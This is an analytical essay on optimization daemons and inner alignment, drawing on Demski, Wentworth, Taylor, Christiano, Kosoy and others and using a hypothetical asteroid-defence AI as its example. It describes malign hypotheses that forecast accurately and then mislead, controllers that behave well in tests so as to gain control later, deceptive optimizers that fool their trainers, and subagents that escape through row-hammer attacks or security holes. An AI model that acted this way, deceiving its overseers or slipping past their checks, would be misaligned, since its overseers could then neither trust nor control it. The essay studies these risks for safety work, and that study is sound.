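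The hope that malign hypotheses must be more complex than benign ones is especially weak when forecasting governments. Demski points out that if the data come from agents with goals, a benign hypothesis has to describe goals and planning too. A good model of a foreign ministry, unlike one of a falling rock, already includes officials who conceal their intentions and wait for the right moment. A malign version could reuse that part of the model, so it might not be much longer than the benign one.

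### Dr Nefarious

A forecast can also give power to a hostile agent who really exists. Wentworth described such a case in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. In it, Dr Nefarious wants to manipulate other agents through their predictions of him, and someone asks a model what he will do. The answer is useful only if it depends on what he will really do, but then he can influence the person who asked by choosing his behaviour accordingly. The person can avoid this only by not asking, but may need to know the answer.

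In the asteroid defence, Dr Nefarious could be a minister who knows that the AI forecasts his government's reactions. He resolves to shoot down any interceptor that crosses his territory unless his country first gets control of a telescope. The AI correctly forecasts that he will otherwise shoot, so it hands over the telescope, possibly without his ever having to state the threat.

Wentworth thinks this case is a badly specified question, though it may look as if a malign agent has taken over part of the AI's model. The search has found the most accurate forecast, which is what the outer objective rewards, but nobody has worked out what the AI's goal should be in this situation. He classes self-fulfilling prophecies and the malign prior as badly specified questions too.

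Demski replied that a problem can be both a bad question and a daemon. A real search lacks some of the information it needs to score its candidates, so a forecaster has to fill the gaps from its prior beliefs. A malign prior therefore has to be solved, whichever category it belongs to. Wentworth accepted that a problem could be both, but held that the bad question should come first, because removing the inner agent would still leave an objective that nobody wants. Demski doubted that a good statement of what people want would also remove the daemons from a prior.

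Wentworth is right about the minister, because a more accurate forecast would only make the threat more effective. Some people will act in a certain way only because the AI will predict them, and the AI needs a policy for responding to them. His account helps less when a hypothesis has forecast accurately for decades and is about to give a false answer. Even if the AI's question is perfectly clear, the AI still has to decide which hypothesis to trust.

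### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

The method that Cohen and his co-authors proposed in 2021 addresses that situation. Demski calls it the consensus algorithm and describes it as follows:

1. Keep a list of leading hypotheses, such as the top 100 or all those with more than 0.01% of the total weight.
2. Make a prediction only if the hypotheses on the list agree. Otherwise, ask for feedback.
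3. Use the feedback to remove hypotheses that were wrong and to add any that now qualify.

The guarantee requires at least one hypothesis on the list to be benign and always at least as accurate as the others. A malign hypothesis then cannot control a prediction. It can only agree with the benign one or prevent the system from predicting anything.

This is a strong result if the condition holds, but the malign prior argument gives reason to doubt that it does. With a threshold of 0.01%, a benign hypothesis stays on the list only if the others together have less than about 10,000 times its weight, a disadvantage of about 13 bits. If hostile hypotheses were 20 bits ahead, they might be the only ones on the list, and they could all give the same false answer.

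Demski has five objections. The mildest is that running 100 hypotheses takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. If each hypothesis had a 10% chance of being safe, about ten would give a good chance of including a safe one, but at 0.01% it would take about 10,000.

Those figures assume that the chances are independent. Demski's second objection is that they probably aren't in machine learning, because a training method that produces one unsafe system will probably produce others. The same applies to an AI that generates all its hypotheses about a government in the same way.

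He also thinks it unrealistic to assume that the benign hypothesis is never less accurate than a malign one. The world is too complicated for any practical hypothesis to be right about everything, and one unlucky guess could remove the benign hypothesis from the list. Cohen thought the assumption was realistic for a system that only imitates a person, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski disagreed because, even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten possible settings each, the imitator would have to consider 10^100 hypotheses to be sure of including an exact copy.

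Another objection is that nobody can put a practical limit on how long the system will take to settle on the correct program, just as nobody could put one on how long the tester would have to wait to see whether a program would print a 0. The system's requests for feedback quickly become rarer, but its operators could not keep it in a safe setting until it had asked its last question, so they would have to be ready to answer at any time.

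The objection Demski calls the deal-breaker is that a malign hypothesis can still control when the system asks for feedback. His example is a self-driving car that stops to request feedback just as it needs to swerve. In the asteroid defence, a malign hypothesis could forecast a government's behaviour accurately for decades, then disagree with the other hypotheses an hour before an interceptor has to launch. People might not be able to answer in time. The AI could have a default for such cases, such as launching anyway, but the malign hypothesis could then control when it is triggered. The method is better suited to forecasts that can wait. If the hypotheses disagree about whether a government will allow a new telescope on its territory, the AI can ask the government and remove the hypotheses that were wrong.

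## The case that a search need not produce or run inner agents

Several writers think that the case for daemons assumes too much. Some doubt that a well-designed search would produce inner agents. Others accept that it might, but point out that an AI can consider an agent without letting it act. A scheming controller can misdirect interceptors only if the asteroid defence AI connects it to them, and a malign hypothesis can distort a decision only if the AI relies on it.

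### World-models as passive data

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the first doubt in a discussion of self-supervised learning, in which a system hides part of its data from itself, predicts the hidden part, and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. He assumed that programmers choose the learning algorithm and that nothing searches for a better one. The algorithm builds a world-model, a huge store of concepts and rules for getting from one concept to another. The programmers know the store's format and how the algorithm edits it, although the contents are too messy to interpret easily. Byrnes called the world-model a passive data structure and therefore not a daemon in the usual sense.

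The asteroid AI's world-model might contain an entry for a foreign minister, with links to his plans, his rivals and his likely response to an interceptor overhead. When the AI needs a forecast, the fixed algorithm follows the links. The entry describes the minister's plans without pursuing them, and it does nothing between forecasts.

Byrnes did not claim that such a system must be safe. The algorithm that reads and edits the world-model might still behave badly, but he would describe that as a fault in an algorithm people wrote. He also became less confident in prediction as a route to safety. His first post about AI safety had relied partly on the idea that an AGI might be safe if it learned only by predicting, and in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* he said he no longer thought the post was great.

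A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gave a more exact condition for safety, which is that no operation in the algorithm is made more likely by its expected effects on the real world. Such an algorithm might plan, but only within the world it is modelling. The commenter was sure it would not hurt anyone "except by freak accident", steal computing power, or interfere with someone reaching for the off switch.

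The same commenter conceded that a deceptive optimizer with real-world goals would do well on the training objective if it "magically appeared", but argued that gradient descent, which trains a model through many small corrections, would be unlikely to create one. This challenges Demski's four-step argument at a different point from Wentworth's objection. Malign candidates may exist and score well, but a search that gradually improves one candidate examines only a tiny part of the space of candidates and may never reach them.

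The person discussing daemons with Byrnes was worried about the search for a world-model, not the finished model. A search for a model that predicts people who plan may have to consider planners among its candidates. Byrnes's assumptions limit this danger by fixing the model's format in advance. The asteroid AI could also store its hypotheses about governments in a fixed format, but its controllers are programs with algorithms of their own, so his argument doesn't cover them. The argument also weakens as the rules linking the concepts become more expressive, because following the links amounts to running a program if the rules can encode any computation.

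### Parts of a mind that never rebel

Taylor's second post from 2017, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, drew a different objection from a reader who thought a well-constructed mind probably wouldn't develop sophisticated daemons at all. The reader observed that low-level systems in the human brain, such as those that process vision, never seem to attempt a takeover. The reader also thought it would be silly to call an optical illusion a daemon, and that calling certain psychological disorders daemons was speculative and possibly a misuse of the word.

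The brain is good evidence that a capable mind can depend on powerful parts that have no goals of their own, but it is weaker evidence about a search for new parts. The visual system does roughly the same job throughout a person's life, and the brain does not test a million alternatives and install the one that scores best. The asteroid AI does something like that whenever it looks for a better controller.

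Shah's point that a sub-agent can pursue a subgoal within limits supports the reader's view in a different way. In his comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, he suggested that he doesn't recheck every word when he writes because rechecking would be a new strategy for him, which he may judge by his overall goals and not just by the goal of writing a good post.

An automated launch authority could follow the same rule, using familiar methods freely but referring any new kind of manoeuvre to the AI. Nudging a harmless asteroid towards the Earth would then need the AI's approval. The rule fails when the authority doesn't recognize that a strategy is new, and a controller that the AI finds by search may not follow the rule.

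For the agent in which one part forms beliefs and another tries to fool it, Shah also suggested letting the belief-forming part see the agent's actions. He thought its inability to see them was the design's bigger flaw, because seeing them would be the easiest way to tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely produces misleading evidence.

### Agents that don't try to fool themselves

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the picture of an agent that considers every possible plan and chooses the one with the highest score. Any scoring method makes mistakes, so choosing the top score favours plans that the method overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the AI's launch plans are equally good and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, it will overrate the best-looking of three plans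 by about 0.85 points and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. The problem is worse if some plans can mislead the evaluator.

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other, about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. Both boys study at first. As the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly higher ratings. Eventually he discovers a plan that scores 10 million in his model of his mother, instead of the usual 8 or 9. It consists of writing a strange series of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle, which the boy who cares about working hard has no reason to do.

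An agent can therefore use its judgement to compare plans without making a high rating its goal. An asteroid AI that cared about impacts would think of some promising launch schedules and choose the best. If it cared only about its own estimate of the impacts, it would gain from any plan that corrupted the estimate. Turner adds that a sensible agent also plans how to spend its thinking time. It would not spend an hour imagining a being that was trying to manipulate it, because it would not expect this to help protect the Earth.

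One of Turner's readers pointed out that the hard-working boy could still make a terrible mistake. After reading some popular neuroscience, he might decide that brain surgery would make him less distractible and ask a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that the boy could misjudge a plan this way, but said the boy would not be looking for plans that he misjudged.

Turner also accepted that one part of a mind could try to fool another. For example, a desire for luxury might propose buying a golden laptop and emphasize that the purchase would stimulate the economy, to win over the person's altruism. He expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts internally, but until it did, the desire for luxury would behave much like a daemon.

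Critics of this view reply that an agent's planner is itself a search for high scores, so it will exploit any flaws in the agent's judgement, especially in unfamiliar situations. Defenders answer that the planner could do this but has no particular reason to. An AI that has learned to deflect asteroids has been rewarded for thinking about orbits and thrusters, never for looking for oddities in its own judgement.

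The defence is persuasive for an AI that chooses among plans it came up with itself. It doesn't cover the way the asteroid AI has been searching for controllers, which is to generate an enormous number of programs and keep whichever scores highest. Turner warns against this kind of search. He is about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against a planner's attempts to exploit it, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner. An AI that followed his advice would leave large parts of the search space unexplored and might miss some excellent controllers.

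### What a candidate can affect while the AI considers it

An AI can inspect a candidate, simulate it or execute it. Inspecting means examining the candidate's description without running it. Simulating means running the candidate, or a model of it, inside the AI's own computers. Executing means letting the candidate affect the world outside those computers. The AI executes a hypothesis by acting on its forecast. The table lists what a candidate can affect in each case.

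| Candidate | Inspected | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, such as setting up a launch authority | The AI's opinion of the plan | The predicted results, if the simulation contains a planner | The interceptors and anything else the plan covers |
| Program, such as a controller | The AI's opinion of the code | Its test score, and also the test computer if the isolation is faulty | Any equipment the AI connects to it |
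| Hypothesis about a government | The AI's opinion of the hypothesis | The forecast | Every decision based on the forecast |

Inspecting a candidate without running it gives it the least influence, and this is enough for a short launch schedule. For a long program, the AI's only practical way to find out what the code does may be to run it. A controller run in simulation can't move a real interceptor, but it can behave well to improve its chances of controlling one later.

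Simulation offers less protection when the AI intends to use what the simulated agent produces. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor's simulated civilization stays inside the computer, but the AI would use its design for a Neptune rocket, which might include robots programmed to pursue the civilization's values. Running hypotheses carries the same risk, because the AI runs them to get forecasts it can act on.

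A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* suggested that even imagining an adversary could give it a way to attack, but was not convinced this would be a problem in practice. The commenter thought an aligned and self-aware AGI would deliberately avoid imagining a hostile superintelligence that could take over its goals, and took some hope from the fact that people rarely fall under the control of adversaries they imagine.

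Another reader explained this by saying that nobody can simulate someone smarter than themselves. A third reader was less sure and described a person whose religious conversion felt like a takeover. The person had been ready to leave, but by then the ideas had taken hold. The comparison with people is not very reassuring for a search over programs, since a computer can run a program whose reasoning the AI doesn't understand.

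### Cartesian and non-Cartesian daemons

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, distinguishes daemons by how they do harm. A Cartesian daemon keeps to the system's intended inputs and outputs and does harm through the output. A non-Cartesian daemon acts outside them, for instance by exploiting the hardware. The name refers to René Descartes, who treated the mind as separate from the physical world.

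A controller that aims an interceptor badly on purpose is a Cartesian daemon, and so is a hypothesis that gives a false forecast. A controller would be a non-Cartesian daemon if it used a row-hammer attack during its tests, for example to raise its recorded score. In such an attack, a program accesses the same row of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring rows. Demski's *Prospectus* also mentions models that exploit security holes to communicate with the outside world.

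Because of this distinction, refusing to execute a suspicious program gives an AI only limited protection. A Cartesian daemon can do little harm until the AI uses its output, but a non-Cartesian daemon can act as soon as the AI runs it in a simulation. A narrow output channel, like the one nostalgebraist described for choosing which items to show users, also gives limited protection, because it restricts what a program can do through the channel but doesn't stop the program from changing the computer's memory.

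Kosoy explained in her comment on Demski's post how she would deal with each kind. She thinks some version of the consensus algorithm could control Cartesian daemons if the learning method had strong theoretical guarantees and started from good enough prior beliefs. The system would give up some capability for safety, and its designers would have to decide how much based on outside dangers, such as a competing AI. Kosoy would use this first AI only to help design a second, not to drive cars. That partly answers Demski's worry about a car that stops for feedback during an emergency, but it wouldn't help an asteroid AI that has to decide on a launch within an hour.

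She had no satisfactory solution for non-Cartesian daemons. One possibility was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, but the extra computation might make it impractical. She also proposed studying the problem with a mathematical model in which a simple core agent can use a separate computer. In this model, a non-Cartesian daemon would be a possible catastrophic side effect of using that computer, assuming the core is too weak to produce such a daemon itself.

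### An answer that becomes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac's story about the paperclip program, is a reply to people who feel safe because their system is not an agent. In the story, the owner of a language model has good reasons to feel safe. The model has no memory, can do only about as much coherent reasoning as a person does in ten seconds, and has no information about what day it is or who it is working for. Its first answer is a sensible recommendation of two online shops.

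The model writes the dangerous program only when its owner asks for a better way to get paperclips. It can do this without any hidden motive, just by identifying a program that calls a language model as an effective method. It has no information about how its owner runs it, so it makes up a command for querying itself.

Veedrac allows that the program might crash if someone ran it, or might only place a lot of unwanted orders. In the disastrous version, one copy of the model detects that the copies are badly coordinated and suggests tracking the remaining time. To make this change, another copy has to recreate the program that called it. Further copies add their own improvements, until one branch of the growing system starts recording its results in a database. That branch becomes much better organized than the rest and shuts them down. The optimizer emerges in the network of programs around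 the model, and the model itself is no smarter than before.

The story is a good argument against the view that a passive world-model is enough to make a system safe, since a model without goals can still describe an agent. But it also supports the distinction between inspecting a candidate and running it, because the program does no harm in the ending where the owner only reads it. The asteroid AI would understand such a program far better than the owner does, but it would also have many more to read and a stronger reason to run the useful ones.

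Veedrac goes on to claim that all models, whatever they are like at first, will eventually kill people through agents, but a work of fiction cannot establish this.

### Searches that their own discoveries can steer

Wentworth's view that a malign agent can win only by manipulating an imperfect search goes back to *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). There he blames the objective for any failure that appears only in new circumstances, provided the search itself succeeded. In the case of evolution, he classes birth control as a failure of the objective, because ancestral selection never covered modern birth control. He classes masturbation as a failure of the inner optimizer, because it was possible all along.

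A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* agreed that the problem would disappear in principle if the objective had a single best solution that people wanted and the search always found it, but thought it "basically impossible" to state what people want that precisely.

Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) uses a ball rolling down a hill to show how a less perfect search can go wrong. Like gradient descent, the ball responds only to the slope directly beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop nearby. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and the one that pushes harder continues to steer it. Over time, the ball ends up beside bumps that are better and better at controlling its path. The bumps become high walls, and the ball crawls along a twisting, almost level channel while much lower ground lies beyond the walls.

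He finds the same pattern in several real systems:

- Chemical systems tend towards states with less free energy, roughly the energy available to do work, but barriers can hold them back. Early in the history of life, some chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in a way that produced more copies of themselves.
- Some genes bias the process that decides which genes an organism passes on. One of Wentworth's examples is a gene that makes its carriers have more sons, which can spread until the species dies out. A reader doubted this because a shortage of females should favour parents who have daughters. The reader then found an explanation, which is that the gene can be on the Y chromosome, so that only sons inherit it.
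- A company looks for ways to make a profit, but its managers choose actions that make them look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, so looking good becomes even less connected with profit.

Readers asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, a low point where a search gets stuck because every small step leads upwards. Wentworth replied that demons come from competition in which the patterns that best steer the search survive. He didn't think this would happen on a surface of random noise, and he didn't know how to measure the conditions that make it possible. Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing process is not necessarily an optimizer. Many of these demons would therefore not count as optimization daemons. They can still ruin a search, even on a task so simple that an inner optimizer would have no advantage.

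One commenter argued that a search running on a computer is much less vulnerable than a physical agent. The search can return to a saved state, restart at random or follow several paths at once. A demon can waste the search's time but can't steal anything from it, whereas an attacker in the physical world can take resources and use them to take more. The asteroid AI could therefore run its search for controllers from a thousand starting points and compare the results. A plan that gave an automated launch authority control of its telescopes would be harder to undo.

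### The tessellating hills

DaemonicSigil tested Wentworth's idea with a simple model in *Tessellating Hills* (2020). The model uses gradient descent to reduce a quantity called the loss, which depends on 17 coordinates:

loss = −x₀ + ε(x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₆s₁₆)

The first term rewards the search for increasing x₀, which represents the intended objective. Each s is a pattern of hills made by adding a few randomly chosen sine waves, and it repeats every 2π in each direction. The number ε is small, so the hills are low at first. But each pattern is multiplied by its own coordinate, so s₃, for example, becomes stronger as the search moves away from zero along x₃. If the ridges in s₃ happen to push the search further along x₃, the pattern strengthens and pushes harder.

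DaemonicSigil started the search with every coordinate at zero, used a constant step size and added a little random noise. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ increased steadily while the other coordinates wandered. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then grew rapidly and diverted the search. Progress slowed after about 3,500 steps, and by step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

DaemonicSigil's model clearly demonstrates that a search can strengthen a pattern that ends up blocking the search's objective. It provides little evidence about how often this happens, because DaemonicSigil built the feedback into the loss and called the model "pretty contrived". The published graphs come from a single run. The hills also have no goals, make no plans and cannot notice that anyone is searching, so the model doesn't show how a scheming controller would arise.

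Readers questioned whether the model shows competition between patterns. One reproduced the effect with a single side coordinate instead of 16, which initially worried DaemonicSigil because it left less room for selection. Some random versions of the smaller model produced no demon, and DaemonicSigil took this as evidence that selection still mattered. Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the search gets caught on the first ridge that isn't at right angles to x₀.

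The number of coordinates could matter too, since a search with more directions to move in is less likely to get trapped. When someone reran the model with 1,000 coordinates for 10,000 steps, the search appeared to be heading for a minimum, but they were unsure whether the settings suited a model of that size. Modern neural networks have far more than 1,000 parameters.

### Refuting an argument and proving safety

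Showing that a story about inner optimizers doesn't fit some system does not prove that the system is safe. Demski makes this complaint about people who argue against the evolutionary story, but it applies to sceptics more widely. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he describes a conversation with someone who took the evolutionary story so literally that they expected inner optimizers only in systems rewarded for pursuing goals, and not in models such as GPT that learn to predict text.

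Another conversation concerned a story in which a model first acquires a rough version of the intended goal and later learns to deceive its trainers. A researcher hoped to keep the model fairly safe by shaping its early goal, for instance by making it cooperative or averse to risk. Demski replied that nobody knew of a formal connection between the outer objective and an inner optimizer's goal, so nobody could guarantee even this loose kind of control. He then told a story in which the two goals had nothing in common. He later thought that telling it might have been a mistake, because they discussed it for the rest of the conversation.

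A commenter thought Demski was undervaluing this kind of work. The commenter considered the central worry to be that any prior beliefs or biases used in a real search will probably be malign, and argued that removing the known reasons to expect this is significant progress, even if there could be other reasons nobody has thought of. Demski replied that he hoped his final version would argue less about what the main point was.

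A good objection should lower the estimated risk, as the commenter says, but an AI that has to protect the Earth for centuries may need more than a lower estimate. For a list of three launch times, it can give the kind of positive argument Demski wants, because nothing in the list could plan, but it has no such argument for a controller with a million instructions. It could refuse to run any controller it didn't fully understand, but then it would have to defend the Earth using only the controllers it did fully understand.

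## The case that a capable agent contains its daemons at a cost

An AI that refuses to run any controller it doesn't fully understand is at little risk from scheming controllers, but it may be much worse at tasks such as deflecting asteroids. In February 2017, Jessica Taylor considered whether a capable agent could use the work of optimizers it doesn't trust without letting them take over. She first argued that an ideal agent should be able to do this. Twelve days later she conceded that doing so would put a real agent at a disadvantage, though she could not say how large.

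### A rocket designed by strangers

The Neptune rocket example comes from *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which Taylor describes as mostly a restatement of Christiano's ideas. Her agent can design the rocket itself or ask a simulated alien civilization for a design. If a working rocket would also help the aliens, they have a reason to design one that reaches Neptune, but the robots on board may serve the aliens' values.

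Taylor thought people with powerful enough computers could face the same temptation, because their easiest way to solve a hard mathematical problem might be to run an unaligned AGI and use its answer.

The agent's state of knowledge puzzled her. The civilization exists only inside the agent's computer, so that computer has already calculated whatever the civilization discovers about rockets. It seems odd that the agent would get a better rocket by simulating others who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

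She built a toy model to find the cause. In it, a rocket design is a string of bits, x. Let S(x) be 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 if it doesn't, and let T(x) be 1 if the design is treacherous and 0 if it is honest. The agent dislikes treachery but cares more about success. With weights chosen only for illustration, the two sides' utilities are:

agent: 2S(x) − T(x)

civilization: 2S(x) + T(x)

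In Taylor's model, a rocket reaches Neptune only if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros. A hash function turns any string into a scrambled string of fixed length. With a good hash function, the only known way to find an input that gives a particular kind of output is to try one input after another. The first bit of the design shows whether the design is treacherous.

Only about one design in 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, would work. An agent that tried a billion billion designs per second would need about 40,000 years on average to find one. But if someone else supplies a design, the agent can check it by calculating a single hash.

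In Taylor's example, the civilization knows two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and the agent knows neither. The civilization sends the treacherous design. The agent calculates the hash, finds the 100 zeros and builds the rocket, which gives it a utility of 1 under the weights above. The honest design would have given it 2, while an honest design picked at random would almost certainly have given it 0.

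In this model, the agent can see from the first bit that the design is treacherous, so the civilization does not deceive it. But the agent has no better option, and it can't repair the design by changing that bit, because this would change the whole hash. A real design could be worse, since the treachery might be hidden somewhere in the robots' software.

The result also depends on how the two sides make decisions. Taylor assumes that both use causal decision theory, which means choosing the action that will cause the best results from now on. Once the agent has received the treacherous design, it would gain nothing by refusing it. If the agent could commit in advance to building only honest rockets, and the civilization knew this, the civilization would do better to send the honest design and get a payoff of 2 than to send the treacherous one, which the agent wouldn't build.

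### Taking over the designer's knowledge

If the agent had both working designs, it would ignore the civilization's message and build the honest design. So the civilization has power in the model only because it knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't. A logical fact is one that calculation alone can establish, such as the hash of a given string. Taylor found this gap "pretty weird" because an idealized agent that is simulating the civilization should in principle be able to learn every logical fact the civilization learns.

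An asteroid defence AI might find that a scheming controller has discovered a fast way to predict how loose piles of rubble break apart. The AI could then work out the method from the controller's calculations, use it in a controller of its own and delete the scheming one.

Taylor knew of a method of reasoning that can't do this, the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which many programs bet on them. Some of these programs have the result of a calculation before the market as a whole does, and the market can get it only through their bets. The inductor is therefore in the same position as the agent waiting for a message from the civilization.

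She thought it might be possible to design a method that learns from every fact it calculates along the way, so that no part contains information the whole lacks. Her main worry was that simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to discover some facts unrelated to those agents. If there were also no direct way to learn from the simulated agents' thoughts, an agent with the wrong values could have knowledge that an agent with the right values could not get as efficiently.

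A reader of the post suggested that an agent with limited computing power might reasonably treat any algorithm it doesn't fully understand as hostile. Suppose the agent's own method takes about 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n. A poorly understood algorithm takes about n² steps and gives nearly the same answer, with a small bias of unknown direction. For a problem of size 50, the agent's method takes about 10^15 steps and the other algorithm about 2,500. The agent has a strong reason to use the faster algorithm but no quick way to check it for the bias.

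Commenters discussed whether the agent could learn what the algorithm knows. One commenter argued that the agent must have some reason to believe the algorithm gives nearly the right answer, and that this reason would probably help the agent learn the underlying facts. The reply was that learning them might take just as unreasonably long as solving the original problem. A reader also suspected, only on intuition, that extracting all the knowledge would conflict with running efficiently.

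The objection is weak in the rocket model, where the valuable knowledge is two strings that the agent could copy from the civilization's memory. It is much more serious for a controller with a million instructions, whose knowledge of rubble piles may be spread throughout its code.

Christiano used the same idea in *Open question*. If a daemon predicts something well, some part of it must do the predicting, so a smaller circuit inside the daemon should be able to do the same. The daemon also has to reason about whether it should predict well, and a designer could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes".

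Eli, a commenter on Christiano's post, saw the appeal of removing the dangerous part but wondered whether the same could be done to a human, by removing everything that doesn't contribute to genetic fitness and seeing whether a smaller fitness-maximizer is left. It is hard to know what to remove, since people use the same curiosity and foresight to feed their children and to write novels.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, are working on a related problem in trained models. They want to understand a model from its internal workings without ever trusting how the model or any of its components responds to inputs. For instance, they would not assume that a component's average over 100 samples matches its average behaviour. One of them describes the aim as breaking "a big, terrifying object" into pieces that can't conspire. If this became practical,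 an AI could use what a controller knows without relying on the controller to behave well.

### Why an efficient agent would still have daemons

In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor withdrew part of her conclusion. She still thought an agent could sometimes learn everything its subagents know, but no longer expected this to be true in general.

One reason is that gathering all of an agent's logical knowledge in one place would be difficult, so an efficient agent would probably spread it across many systems. For example, it might train simple neural networks to do small tasks, and some of those networks could turn out to be misaligned subagents.

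Faulty hardware can also change a subagent's goal. An agent can protect the goal with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, but this uses resources that could have gone into the task. Even on perfect hardware, an agent may save a lot of work by using approximate methods. Taylor's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which estimates probabilities from random samples and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If the agent uses MCMC to choose its subagents' goals, some subagents will get the wrong goals.

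Most random errors would break a subagent. An error produces a daemon only if it changes the subagent's goal and leaves its ability to plan intact. That may be rare, but it would have many chances to happen in a large agent.

Taylor pictures such an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals on the next level, and their own subagents below them. A goal can be corrupted at any level. Suppose each agent has three subagents and there are ten levels below the top, which makes 88,572 subagents. If one handover in 100 goes wrong, and the errors are independent, about 886 subagents will receive a goal that their parent did not intend. Nearly 10% of the subagents on the lowest level will have an error in the chain of handovers leading to them. Even if only one handover in a million goes wrong, the chance of at least one error in the tree is about 8%.

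An agent could keep reducing the error rate, but eventually the extra checking would use more resources than it saved by preventing errors. Taylor concludes that a maximally efficient agent will have some daemons and will use part of its resources to defend itself against them. She calls these defences an immune system.

### Whale cancer

Taylor also argued that some defence against daemons is compatible with maximal efficiency. If daemons take over an AI, they face the same problem, because their own subagents may become daemons and take over from them. Either they have effective defences or something else replaces them. Unless this goes on forever, the process ends with an agent that has effective defences.

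Taylor's analogy is cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't gather food, and it would need its own protection against cancer to survive for long. Any organism that lived as successfully as a whale would also have to spend resources fighting cancer. Whales are therefore at no particular disadvantage compared with rivals that use the same strategies but have other values. She admits that the argument is not very formal and that making it precise would probably require a different approach.

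The argument is reassuring about competition between kinds of agents, but much less so about any one agent. An individual whale still dies of its cancer. A controller that seized the interceptors might soon lose them to one of its own subagents, but it would need only a few minutes to push an asteroid towards the Earth. People who depend on a single asteroid AI need that AI to survive, so it doesn't help them that its daemons would have daemons too.

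### Hardware that the goal leaves out

An immune system protects only what the agent cares about. Taylor's example is an agent with "platonic goals", meaning it cares only about a logical world. Its designers might tell it to maximize utility in an idealized computer where memory never fails, then run it on a real computer vulnerable to row-hammer attacks.

The agent would defend itself against subagents whose goals had been corrupted by errors in MCMC, since those errors can happen in the idealized computer, but not against subagents that use row hammer, because that attack is impossible in the only world it cares about. A subagent that did care about the physical world could then use row hammer unopposed.

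The asteroid AI cares about the physical Earth, so it has a reason to protect its hardware. But it might give a mathematical task, such as proving that a steering formula is correct, to a subagent that cares only about mathematics. That subagent would have no such reason, so its defences would leave the hardware exposed, and the AI would have to protect it from outside the subagent.

Taylor notes that efficient logical reasoning usually involves some learning from experience, as in a logical inductor, and that the part of an agent that learns this way could discover hardware faults. The danger from daemons is that some effects of those faults would be adversarial rather than random. She suggests that an agent might be safer if it tried to have little effect on anything. Such an agent would also try to have little effect on the physical world, even if its designers could not specify that world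 precisely.

### The price of defence at every level

An agent could trade some efficiency for better defences, but only if the loss didn't cripple it. Taylor compares the problem to security in human society. Suppose the world spends 10% more on preventing nations from taking it over, each nation spends 10% more on protecting itself against its cities, and each city does the same against individuals, all the way down to the organelles inside cells. Total spending on security then rises by far more than 10%.

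The work of defence adds up similarly in an agent with ten levels. If defending each level adds 10% of the original work, the total doubles. If each level instead adds 10% to all the work so far, including the other levels' defences, the total is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original. The gap between these totals grows quickly in deeper trees.

| Levels with 10% extra | Total cost if the extras add | Total cost if they compound |
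|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| 50 | 6 times | 117 times |

The number of levels grows with the size of the task. If each agent divides its task in two, a task with a million pieces needs about 20 levels and one with a trillion pieces needs about 40. Over that range, the total rises from 3 to 5 times the original amount if the extras add, and from 6.7 to about 45 times if they compound.

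In both cases, there is no upper limit on how many times more computing power a defended agent could need than an undefended one. No one could prove that it never needs more than, say, ten times as much, because a large enough task would always require more. Taylor was unsure whether real agents have this "fractal" structure, with the same problem repeating at every level, but she expected the possibility alone to make a formal analysis of alignment harder.

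The calculation may overstate the overhead by assuming that every level needs equally strong defences. Optimization that is reliably too weak to produce daemons satisfies one of the four conditions Yudkowsky lists on Arbital. A subagent that only keeps a telescope's mirror clean would need almost no defence against daemons. If only three of the ten levels contained subagents capable of a takeover, the overhead would be about 30%.

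### Daemons all the way down

The whale argument assumes that a series of takeovers eventually ends with an agent that can defend itself. In a comment on Taylor's immune system post, Christiano said it was relatively plausible that this never happens and that it is "daemons all the way down".

A sophisticated agent in such a world might accept that it will sometimes lose influence to its own daemons. It might itself be a daemon inside a larger agent and sometimes take over that agent. If it gained as much influence on average as it lost, it would not need to spend resources on defending itself against daemons.

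The main threat to such agents would be defectors that did build immune systems. A defector could take over its parent without being vulnerable to its own subagents, so it would gain influence at everyone else's expense. Christiano thought strong enough competition inside the system would eliminate the defectors, presumably because they would have to spend resources on defences while their rivals did not.

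This scenario reverses the whale argument. Taylor assumes that every successful rival has to spend resources on an immune system, so having one doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage. In Christiano's scenario, the most efficient rivals have none. An agent that wants to keep its original values then has to spend resources that its competitors don't, and this overhead keeps growing with the size of its tasks.

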